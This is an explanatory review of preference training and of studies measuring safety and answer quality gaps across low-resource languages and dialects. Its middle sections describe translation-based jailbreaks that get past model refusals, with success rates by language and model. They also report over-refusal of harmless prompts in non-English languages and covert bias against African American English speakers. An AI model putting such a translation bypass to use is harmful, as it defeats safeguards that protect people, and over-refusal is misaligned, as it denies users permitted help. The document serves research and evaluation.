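# Safety and quality gaps for low-resource languages and non-standard dialects after preference training

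## How preference training works, and where language and dialect enter it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, first on example answers and then on judgements of which of two answers is better. The model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests mostly during this later training. The examples and judgements have been mainly in English, and mainly in the standard English of schools and newspapers. People also ask these assistants questions in many other languages and varieties of English, and since 2023 a growing number of studies have measured how the assistants respond.

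### From web text to an assistant

Suppose a parent types "How do I bring down a small child's fever?", once in English and once in Hausa. Hausa has more than 94 million speakers in West and Central Africa, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech-translation benchmark for Nigerian languages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text rather than acting as an assistant. Given the fever question, it may well produce three more questions about fevers, as a web page might. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Most later assistants follow some version of that method.

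Languages differ in how much pretraining text they have. A model's ability to answer questions about fevers in Hausa comes from Hausa pages or carries over from other languages, and there are far fewer Hausa pages than English ones. The web collection FineWeb2 covers 1,871 languages, according to *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources that exist for each of the world's languages (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026). But a covered language may have very little text, or only machine-translated text.

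The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts supplied by the contractors themselves or by OpenAI's customers. After this stage, the model answers the English fever question instead of producing more questions. The InstructGPT data were over 96% English. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) counted the languages in later public datasets and found that the share of English differs a good deal.

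In the last stage, preference training, the model writes several answers to the same question and a rater ranks them. The rater might place an answer that explains when to call a doctor above one that rambles. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Researchers often call supervised fine-tuning and preference training together "alignment".

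To learn from these choices, a training method needs some assumption about how the quality of two answers leads a rater to pick one. The usual assumption, from InstructGPT to recent methods such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer to a prompt a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so raters should choose A roughly 73 times in a hundred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result.

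Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second network whose scores are fitted to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

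The same method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer pairs a harmful request with one answer that complies and one that declines, and raters prefer the second. InstructGPT was not trained to refuse in this way. Its raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They left refusal training to later versions.

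The formula does not refer to language. A reward model trained on English pairs will also score a Hausa answer, but that score is an extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues justify the drift penalty partly by noting that it keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty only limits drift during training, so it does not help with a language in which the scores were unreliable from the start.

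### Who rates the answers

The InstructGPT raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In a voluntary survey of them, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), 52.6% described themselves as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as White. English-dominant raters therefore need not be American. The InstructGPT raters had also passed OpenAI's screening test, which measured, among other things, how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes excellent English as a normal requirement for this kind of work.

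According to a footnote in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, raters were generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but some put simple prompts in other languages through a translation service and rated the result. The Hausa fever question would then either drop out of the data or be rated in English translation, without anyone judging the Hausa.

The prompts were also biased. They came from people with access to OpenAI's interface, and for most of the project access went through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward model depended on particular raters. It predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose judgements it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters held out of training. The drop is small, but both groups were hired through the same process, so this is weak evidence about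 how well the scores would match the preferences of Hausa speakers.

Preference data have since become more varied. *mR3* (2025), a project that trains multilingual reward models, uses a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The set spans 126 languages, but English makes up 52% of it and Polish, Russian and Chinese another 22%, so the other 120 or so languages share the remaining quarter. *mR3* also uses HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 human-rated pairs in 13 languages. *MENLO* (2025), from Meta, adds 6,423 pairs across 47 language varieties, an average of about 137 per variety. It is hard to know how much commercial developers use such data, because many keep their preference data private, as Meta did for Llama 2 Chat.

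The rater may also be a machine. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, three had learned from GPT-4's preferences, with no human raters at that stage. Such training depends on how well a model can judge answers in the language concerned, and the evidence on this is mixed. *MENLO* found that AI judges still fell short of human annotators. *CroCo* (2026) tested newer reward models on English prompts and answers translated into 23 other languages, and found that the best of them could tell good answers from poor ones across languages. It also found that language matters within a preference pair as well as across the dataset. In six of seven languages, DPO training gave worse results when the prompt was in the same language as the rejected answer but not the preferred one than when the prompt and preferred answer matched. The largest gap was 4.7 points, in French.

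### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples, however many people speak it. Researchers use the label more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in computational linguistics and found this label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 such papers closely. Missing data was the most common reason given for the label. Others were a language's weak position in schools and government, a shortage of trained linguists or of speakers with computers, a lack of basic software, and how little say communities have in what others build for them.

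The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well resourced it is. Millions of people speak Quechua, and more than 121 million speak Nigerian Pidgin by *NaijaS2ST*'s count, yet researchers describe both as low-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for each, and 73.6% scored below 10. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was only 0.456. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their speaker numbers would suggest because institutions and volunteers have worked on them. Malay scores 24, partly because closely related material tends to be filed under Indonesian in datasets.

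For preference training, it is more useful to divide languages by type of data. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. Pretraining uses unlabelled text, while the two later stages use labelled data in the form of example answers and preference judgements. One class has about as much unlabelled text as the best-served languages but less labelled data, so a language can have plenty of data for pretraining and little for the later stages.

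### Dialects and their rules

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group and has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. No sharp linguistic test separates dialects from languages. Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages, although their speakers generally understand each other. Many people refer to the varieties of Chinese as dialects, although their speakers often cannot understand each other. The Linguistic Society of America gives both examples in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). It passed the resolution after much of the press and public objected to a Californian school board's decision to take account of its pupils' African American English when teaching them standard English.

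African American English (AAE) is a variety that many Black Americans speak. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety of American schools, the press and most training data. The resolution called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, give this pair:

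- AAE: I be in my office by 7:30.
- SAE: I am usually in my office by 7:30.

The "be" here is what linguists call habitual "be", not a mistake for "am". It marks something that happens regularly, which is why the SAE version needs the word "usually". It has its own negative ("she don't be tired") and its own question form ("Do John be cooking dinner?"). Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a 1998 experiment in which the linguist Janice Jackson showed five- and six-year-olds a picture of Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster ill in bed with none. When asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who spoke AAE pointed to Cookie Monster, because he is the one who habitually eats them, while the children who spoke only SAE pointed to Elmo. When asked who *is* eating cookies, the AAE speakers also chose Elmo, which showed that they knew both forms and distinguished between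 them.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) lists other regular features of AAE, including "finna" for the immediate future, "ain't" as a general negator, and sentences without "is" or "are".

Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, is a creole, meaning that it grew out of contact between languages, in this case English, Malay, Tamil and several Chinese varieties. It uses short particles such as *lah*, *meh* and *hor* to carry meaning. In *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation*, Foo and Ng (2024) tried to separate the functions of these particles by computer. Singlish word order also follows patterns. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier linguistic descriptions for a coding guide to Singaporean English, which lists features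 such as leaving the question word in place ("You buy what?").

Nigerian English is a variety of English, distinct from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a creole. It is one of the 77 varieties in eWAVE, a world atlas of English grammar. The atlas maps 235 grammatical features across these varieties (Ehret, 2020, *New version of eWAVE The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English*), which is possible only because the varieties have stable patterns.

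Counting data by language can hide a shortage of data in a particular dialect, a problem that mostly does not arise for separate languages. A figure like "96% English" does not show how much of that English is AAE or Singlish. Although English has more data than any other language, Previlon and colleagues treat AAE as low-resource in its own right, and the first public corpus of recorded AAE speech dates only from 2018.

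### Three gaps and one explanation

Discussions of this subject often run together three failures that researchers measure in different ways.

One gap is that a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in another language. Studies measure this with the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it an attack or jailbreak success rate.

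Models can also judge speakers unfairly. The request may be harmless and written in SAE, such as asking the model to suggest a job for somebody, but the problem comes from what the model infers from how that person writes. Hofmann and colleagues measured this by giving models texts in AAE and SAE and comparing the models' predictions about the writers. The person harmed may not be the user, and may never know that a model was involved.

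The last problem is worse answers to ordinary requests. A parent who asks in Hausa about a fever may get vaguer or less accurate advice than an English speaker would, or a model may misread the "be" in an AAE speaker's request. A test of refusals would miss this problem because the requests aren't dangerous.

Safety and quality can conflict. A model with very poor Hausa may fail to refuse a harmful request but answer in text too garbled to use, and whether that counts as unsafe depends on the scoring. A model that refused everything in Hausa would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but be useless to the parent.

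The common explanation for all three problems is that preference data are mostly in English, and mostly standard English, so what the model learns from them doesn't carry over to other languages and dialects. This is plausible but needs testing, and there are other possible explanations. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and listed the shortage of native-language preference data alongside uneven pretraining coverage, poor transfer of what the model has learned about safety, and tests that overlook local culture. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that unfair judgements start earlier, with human stereotypes in the training text. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT follow instructions in languages that hardly occurred in its fine-tuning data, which is some evidence that alignment can carry over. However, they gave hand-picked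 examples rather than measurements, and the model often replied in English.

Comparing languages will not settle this easily, because most languages that lack preference data also lack pretraining text. Joshi and colleagues' class of languages with plenty of text but few labels is a partial exception. A better test is to compare the same model before and after alignment to see whether the gap was already there. This works for unfair judgements and for the quality of ordinary answers. It works less well for refusals, because a model that has only been pretrained has not been trained to refuse in any language, so a gap can appear only after alignment, whatever its cause. A better experiment for refusals is to add preference data in a language that lacks it, change nothing else, and measure how much of the gap closes.

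## How often refusals fail in different languages, from 2023 to 2026

Two 2023 papers showed that refusals often fail outside English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, against less than 1% in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that unsafe answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even for users with no bad intent. It became the standard view that refusals fail more often in low-resource languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues still came to that conclusion in their 2026 review. However, in a much larger measurement from the same year, about a third of the model configurations failed most often in English.

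### What the 79% counts

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions from a benchmark called AdvBench, machine-translated them into 12 languages, and gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Human annotators then marked each response as answering the request, refusing it, or unclear. These are the results for eight of the 12 languages and for English, in percent:

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
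|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 79% of harmful requests in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. This is a reasonable measure of the risk from someone who can try several languages, but it doesn't describe what speakers of any one language would meet. No single language comes near 79%, and the average over the four is about 35%. The figure also gives the low-resource languages four chances and English only one. The same any-of-four count gives 22% for the mid-resource languages in the study and 11% for the high-resource ones, so a large gap remains when the number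 of chances is equal.

Because some responses were unclear, a low unsafe-response rate in the table can mean either that a model refused or that it didn't understand the request. Guarani and Bengali have similar unsafe-response rates, 16% and 13%, but GPT-4 refused 81% of the Bengali requests and only 18% of the Guarani ones. In Guarani, it often identified the language or translated the request into English instead of responding to it. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues found the same weakness with other prompts, with GPT-4 giving relevant responses in only 80% of low-resource cases, against almost 100% in high-resource languages. A model whose Guarani improves may therefore start to look less safe in that language because it can now answer the requests.

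Translation is another possible source of error, since a badly translated request may no longer be harmful. Deng and colleagues' MultiJail benchmark has 315 English prompts, each translated by humans into nine other languages. When they replaced the human translations with machine translations, the average unsafe-response rate rose only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%, though some individual prompts may still have been badly translated.

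By 2024, the pattern appeared to vary between models. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models on 100 harmful prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages, and compared the results with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 failed significantly more often in languages with less text. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant relationship.

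### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

An unsafe-response rate depends on how safe the model is in general, how well it handles the language, and how translation affected the particular prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate these effects separately. They gave the 315 MultiJail prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every configuration, or about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human annotators 93% and 97% of the time.

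Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. A pupil's exam mark depends both on the pupil's ability and on how hard the questions were, and the theory estimates the two separately from many pupils' answers to many questions. Here the pupils are models, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that a model responds safely to a prompt in a given language is

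P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ: how safely the model behaves in general, with English as the baseline.
- δ: how much safer (if positive) or less safe (if negative) this model is in this language than in English.
- β: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ: how much harder the language makes prompts in general, for all models.
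- τ: the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example, a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0.2, and a model has θ = 1. In English, the square bracket is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and σ(2 × 0.8) is about 0.83, so the model responds safely about 83% of the time. If δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the bracket is (1 − 0.2) − (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) = −0.2, and σ(2 × −0.2) is about 0.40, so the model responds safely about 40% of the time.

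A plain unsafe-response rate would show only a rise from 17% to 60%. The equation splits the drop of 1.0 inside the bracket into three parts: 0.2 because this model is weak in Swahili, 0.3 because Swahili is harder for models generally, and 0.5 because of this prompt. Since half the drop comes from this prompt, it makes sense for a developer to check its translation before retraining the model. The equation also allows for a model handling a prompt more safely in Swahili than in English, which happens whenever δ is larger than γ and τ together.

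The responses alone can't separate γ from τ. If γ for Swahili goes up by 0.1 and every Swahili τ goes down by 0.1, the predictions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulations, this selection worked well when translation made about as many prompts easier as harder, but it did worse than a random choice when translation made half of the prompts harder and none easier. The estimates from the real data are closer to the balanced case, with 59% of the gaps positive and 41% negative. However, these estimates also depend on the selection, so individual τ values should be treated with some caution.

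The equation predicted responses fairly well when Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time and predicted its responses from the others. In about 87% of pairs containing one safe and one unsafe response, the equation gave the safe response a higher probability of being safe. Because τ can't be estimated for a language that was left out, these predictions relied on θ, β and α alone. Knowing which models are safer and which prompts are harder therefore helps a lot in predicting the safety of responses in a new language.

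### Models that fail most often in English

Both the raw rates and the equation showed 22 of the 61 configurations to be least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the eight that answer without reasoning first, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The eight that reason first had much lower rates, but these were also higher in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%). GPT models fit the 2023 findings better, and often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

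The 22 configurations are not fully independent, because configurations of the same model behave mostly alike. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. Without Grok, the count falls to 6 of 45 configurations. DeepSeek's configurations had unsafe-response rates of only 2.9% to 3.0% over all languages, so English was probably only slightly less safe than its other languages. Still, a failure rate of 35% in English alone is unexpected under the usual account of English-centred training.

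After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, both low-resource languages, were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next. A test that uses each prompt only once is therefore less reliable in these languages, which are also the ones that most need testing.

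Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, but at least one open-weight model behaves similarly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports unsafe-response rates for eight open models on translated prompts. Llama-70B's rate was 11.9% in English. Among the eleven other languages alphabetically from Albanian to Estonian, only Chinese had a higher rate, at 12.2%. The rate was 1.2% in Dutch and 0.8% in Estonian. Dutch text is plentiful, so the low Dutch rate is unlikely to mean that Llama-70B failed to understand the prompts. Olmo-32B, by contrast, had a higher rate in Albanian (17.6%) than in English (4.1%). Qwen-27B and gpt-oss stayed below 1% in all twelve languages.

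Nobody has explained the reversal yet. MultiJail's prompts, which English speakers wrote, may work best in English, but this would not explain why the reversal is concentrated in certain companies' models, since every model received the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. It is unclear why that would show up more in English than in Bengali, and finding out would take experiments on the models' internal workings.

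### Checks on the reversal

A model that responds harmlessly in Javanese because it hasn't understood the question would look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by having a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, sort Grok's responses into genuine ones and failures to understand. It classified 2.2% of the responses in the three low-resource languages as failures to understand: 4.0% in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Excluding these changed each language's unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point. The corrected rates were 22.3% for English, 16.1% for Javanese, 15.0% for Swahili and 12.5% for Bengali, so the reversal remains, with English still having the highest rate.

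This check catches only obvious failures to understand a request. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so if Grok refused a Javanese request because it recognized a single alarming word, the response would count as understanding.

Translation quality explained only roughly 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific gap (correlation about −0.10). But when native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, they judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. That means 11% were flawed, even though the benchmark relied on human translators.

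A few of these mistakes had large effects. An English prompt about starting a car without its key was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming the car up. The Bengali version had the second-largest τ of any prompt-language pair in the study, and only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe. A mistranslation can therefore make responses to a harmless question look like safety failures. In other cases the translation was perfect but the idea was foreign to the culture. Fixing those cases requires localized prompts rather than better translation.

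Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a second benchmark that uses machine translation and shares only four of its ten languages with MultiJail. This time, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The total was similar to MultiJail's, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it. These results are good evidence that the reversal isn't specific to MultiJail or Grok, but weaker evidence about any particular model, especially because this run collected only one response per prompt.

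GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing that prompt still counts as safe, so a model that refuses more prompts of every kind outside English will look safer in those languages than it is.

Some models wrongly refuse safe prompts more often in other languages than in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) evaluated Qwen2.5-7B on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that merely sound dangerous. The model refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from models that were least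 safe in English, and found that the models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in low-resource languages. This confirms the labels, but it doesn't show whether the same models would also refuse harmless questions in those languages.

### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Global Security Blind Spots*, which covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, mean failure rates after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

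Restricting the measure to requests that got a safe answer in English isolates the effect of translation. It leaves out requests that get an unsafe answer in any language, which an attacker gains nothing by translating. But the measure can't detect a model that is less safe in English than in other languages, because it excludes the English failures.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts and gives 20 unsafe answers in English and 12 in another language. Of those 12 prompts, 8 were safe in English. The full results are:

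| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The model is safer overall in the other language, with an unsafe-response rate of 12% against 20% in English. A measure like Migone's can suggest the opposite because it uses only the top row, the 80 prompts that were safe in English. Of those, 8 (10%) were unsafe in the other language. But of the 88 prompts that were safe in the other language, 16 (18%) were unsafe in English. Translating prompts into English would therefore have got past this model's refusals more often than translating them out of English.

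Chance can also produce a positive result when there is no gap between languages. If a model gives unsafe answers to a random 10% of harmful requests in every language, it will still fail in another language on 10% of the requests it handled safely in English. Zhang and colleagues found that responses in low-resource languages are especially inconsistent from one attempt to the next, so chance may account for part of any such rate.

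Grok's reversal and Migone's high failure rates can therefore both be true. But Migone's result is unlikely to be just a product of the measure. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same evaluation, with ten models, 78 low-resource languages and more than 210,000 responses. It reports the overall change in the unsafe-response rate, with the English failures included. The rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models, by about 15 or by 6 to 9 for others, and by less than 6 for models that were already unsafe in every language. Most of these models did get worse outside English. These increases are smaller than the 21.9% to 44.4% might suggest, and they are the better figures for comparing one language with another.

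Welo Data has a commercial interest in the finding because it helps developers build multilingual evaluation systems. Migone is its vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). This interest makes an independent replication desirable but doesn't justify dismissing the numbers.

Migone also found that the measure can't be used to rank models. The study applied the condition of being safe in English in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. This can happen because the condition leaves each model with a different set of prompts. A model that is safe in English on 95 prompts out of 100 is tested on harder prompts in translation than one that is safe on only 60, since those 60 are likely to be the most blatant requests.

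### Different languages and different models

The two studies also cover different sets of languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are the only low-resource languages among MultiJail's ten. Welo Data found the highest unsafe-response rates in Africa's Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo language families, where the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher than in low-resource Indo-European languages. (If the rate in an Indo-European language was 20%, this would mean about 29% to 32%.) It found smaller gaps in Indo-European and Austronesian languages. Bengali is Indo-European and Javanese is Austronesian, so Swahili is MultiJail's only language from the worst-affected families. Testing only on MultiJail could easily miss much of what Welo Data found.

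Migone's evidence is weakest for the differences between language families. Machine translation is also worst in some of these languages, and Migone concedes that garbled translations could explain why the languages rank in a common order across models. If the translation system garbles one language, every model receives the same garbled text, and that language will stand out for all of them. The differences between models are harder to explain this way, and they remained after all of Migone's controls.

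The choice of models matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a quarter of their configurations used Grok models. The reversal would have looked more common in a sample with a larger share of Grok models, and less common in one with fewer. Neither study supports a general claim about language models and low-resource languages, and the most useful results are those for a specific model in a specific language.

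### One small model in three tests

Three studies from 2026 tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, so we can see how much the result depends on the test. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small replication on a laptop, using prompts from the HarmBench benchmark in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the other five languages combined (9.3%), with 5 to 8 in each language. Twenty-four of the 35 were responses to prompts that included background text with the request.

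Gaikwad started with 100 prompts but dropped 25 that asked for copyrighted text. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so it only appeared to behave well in Yoruba because it lacked the ability to comply. A small classifier labelled the remaining responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. The statistical test (p = 0.0013) treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 prompts in five languages, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. Gaikwad presents the experiment as proof that a gap exists and does not rely on any single percentage.

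Gaikwad also compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and takes the fall as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The two figures aren't very comparable, because the 79% is the rate of success in at least one of four languages. The rates are close in the two languages that both studies tested. In Bengali, Yong and colleagues measured 13.3% for GPT-4 and Gaikwad measured 10.7% for Llama. In Hindi, the figures are 6.5% and 9.3%. The similar rates don't show a lack of progress either, because the models and prompts differ.

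The same Llama model did considerably worse on XSTest. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found that it refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop was significant in 9 of 11 languages. The model did worse in Turkish than in Bengali even though Turkish has far more text on most measures of web data, which is another sign that the amount of text doesn't fully explain the differences between languages.

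Gaikwad's test found the model less safe in Yoruba than in English, but a third test found the opposite. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rate was 12 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English, but 23 points lower in Yoruba. The study attributes the lower rate to poor comprehension of Yoruba rather than better safety. The English rate must also explain part of the difference between the two tests, because a 23-point drop requires an English rate of at least 23%, while a model with no unsafe answers in English cannot improve in Yoruba.

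GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, so it evidently understood Yoruba well enough to cause harm in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate differed little between the two languages. A fair test of refusals in a low-resource language must therefore also measure comprehension and be hard enough that some refusals fail in English too.

Discarding unusable responses does not fully solve this problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports rates only for the responses that the researchers could score. Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic prompts, so its Amharic score of 9.0% covers only the minority that it answered coherently. Those prompts are not a random selection, and the rate may be quite different from that of a model that is better at Amharic.

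### Stronger models and models that use tools

A July 2026 comparison, *AIR-BENCH Live*, scored 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. The strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect safety scores in all four. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower over all four languages than in English alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, while DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek R1 each gained 0.03. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined sample, the differences between English and the other three languages are about a third larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, would score roughly 0.49 in the other languages, compared with 0.65 in English.

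Perfect scores are encouraging, but they also mean the prompts were too easy to reveal any remaining difference between languages in these two models. The benchmark covers only three languages besides English, so it provides little evidence about languages like Guarani or Hmong.

Many models now act as agents, carrying out steps such as fetching web pages as well as writing answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models a tool for retrieving pages and separately varied the language of the request, the page and the required response. On average, the models used the tool for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in other languages, and the rate was higher in other languages for every model. Translating the retrieved page had no consistent effect on harm in the eight models where the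 comparison was possible. The language of the request therefore mainly affected whether models began the task, which a test of only the final answer could miss.

Nawal and colleagues also separated the harmless responses into real refusals, remarks about difficulty with the language, and unusable text. Yong and colleagues had pointed to this distinction in 2023 with their "unclear" category, but most studies since then have not made it consistently.

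It's also uncertain which part of a product fails. Companies often place separate classifiers around a model to block dangerous requests or answers, and these may have their own weaknesses outside English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and hacking risks, concludes that nobody yet knows whether the failures come from the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the two separately. Zhang and colleagues' audit of Grok offers a small piece of evidence. The interface blocked only about 0.5% of requests across English, Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, so visible blocking can't explain Grok's higher failure rate in English.

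## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to refuse it

A model may answer a harmful request in Swahili because it didn't recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but still didn't refuse. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened. If the model didn't recognise the harm, it probably needs a better grasp of Swahili, which comes mostly from pretraining. Otherwise, it lacks a strong enough link between harm and refusal, which alignment is supposed to provide.

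Several studies from 2026 examine the internal computations of open models to try to tell whether they fail to recognise harm or recognise it but fail to refuse. The answer seems to depend on the language. In languages such as Swahili, models contain some information about harm but often don't refuse. In the languages with the least data, that information is weak or missing.

### Measuring a request against the refusal direction

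A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually read these activations at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to answer.

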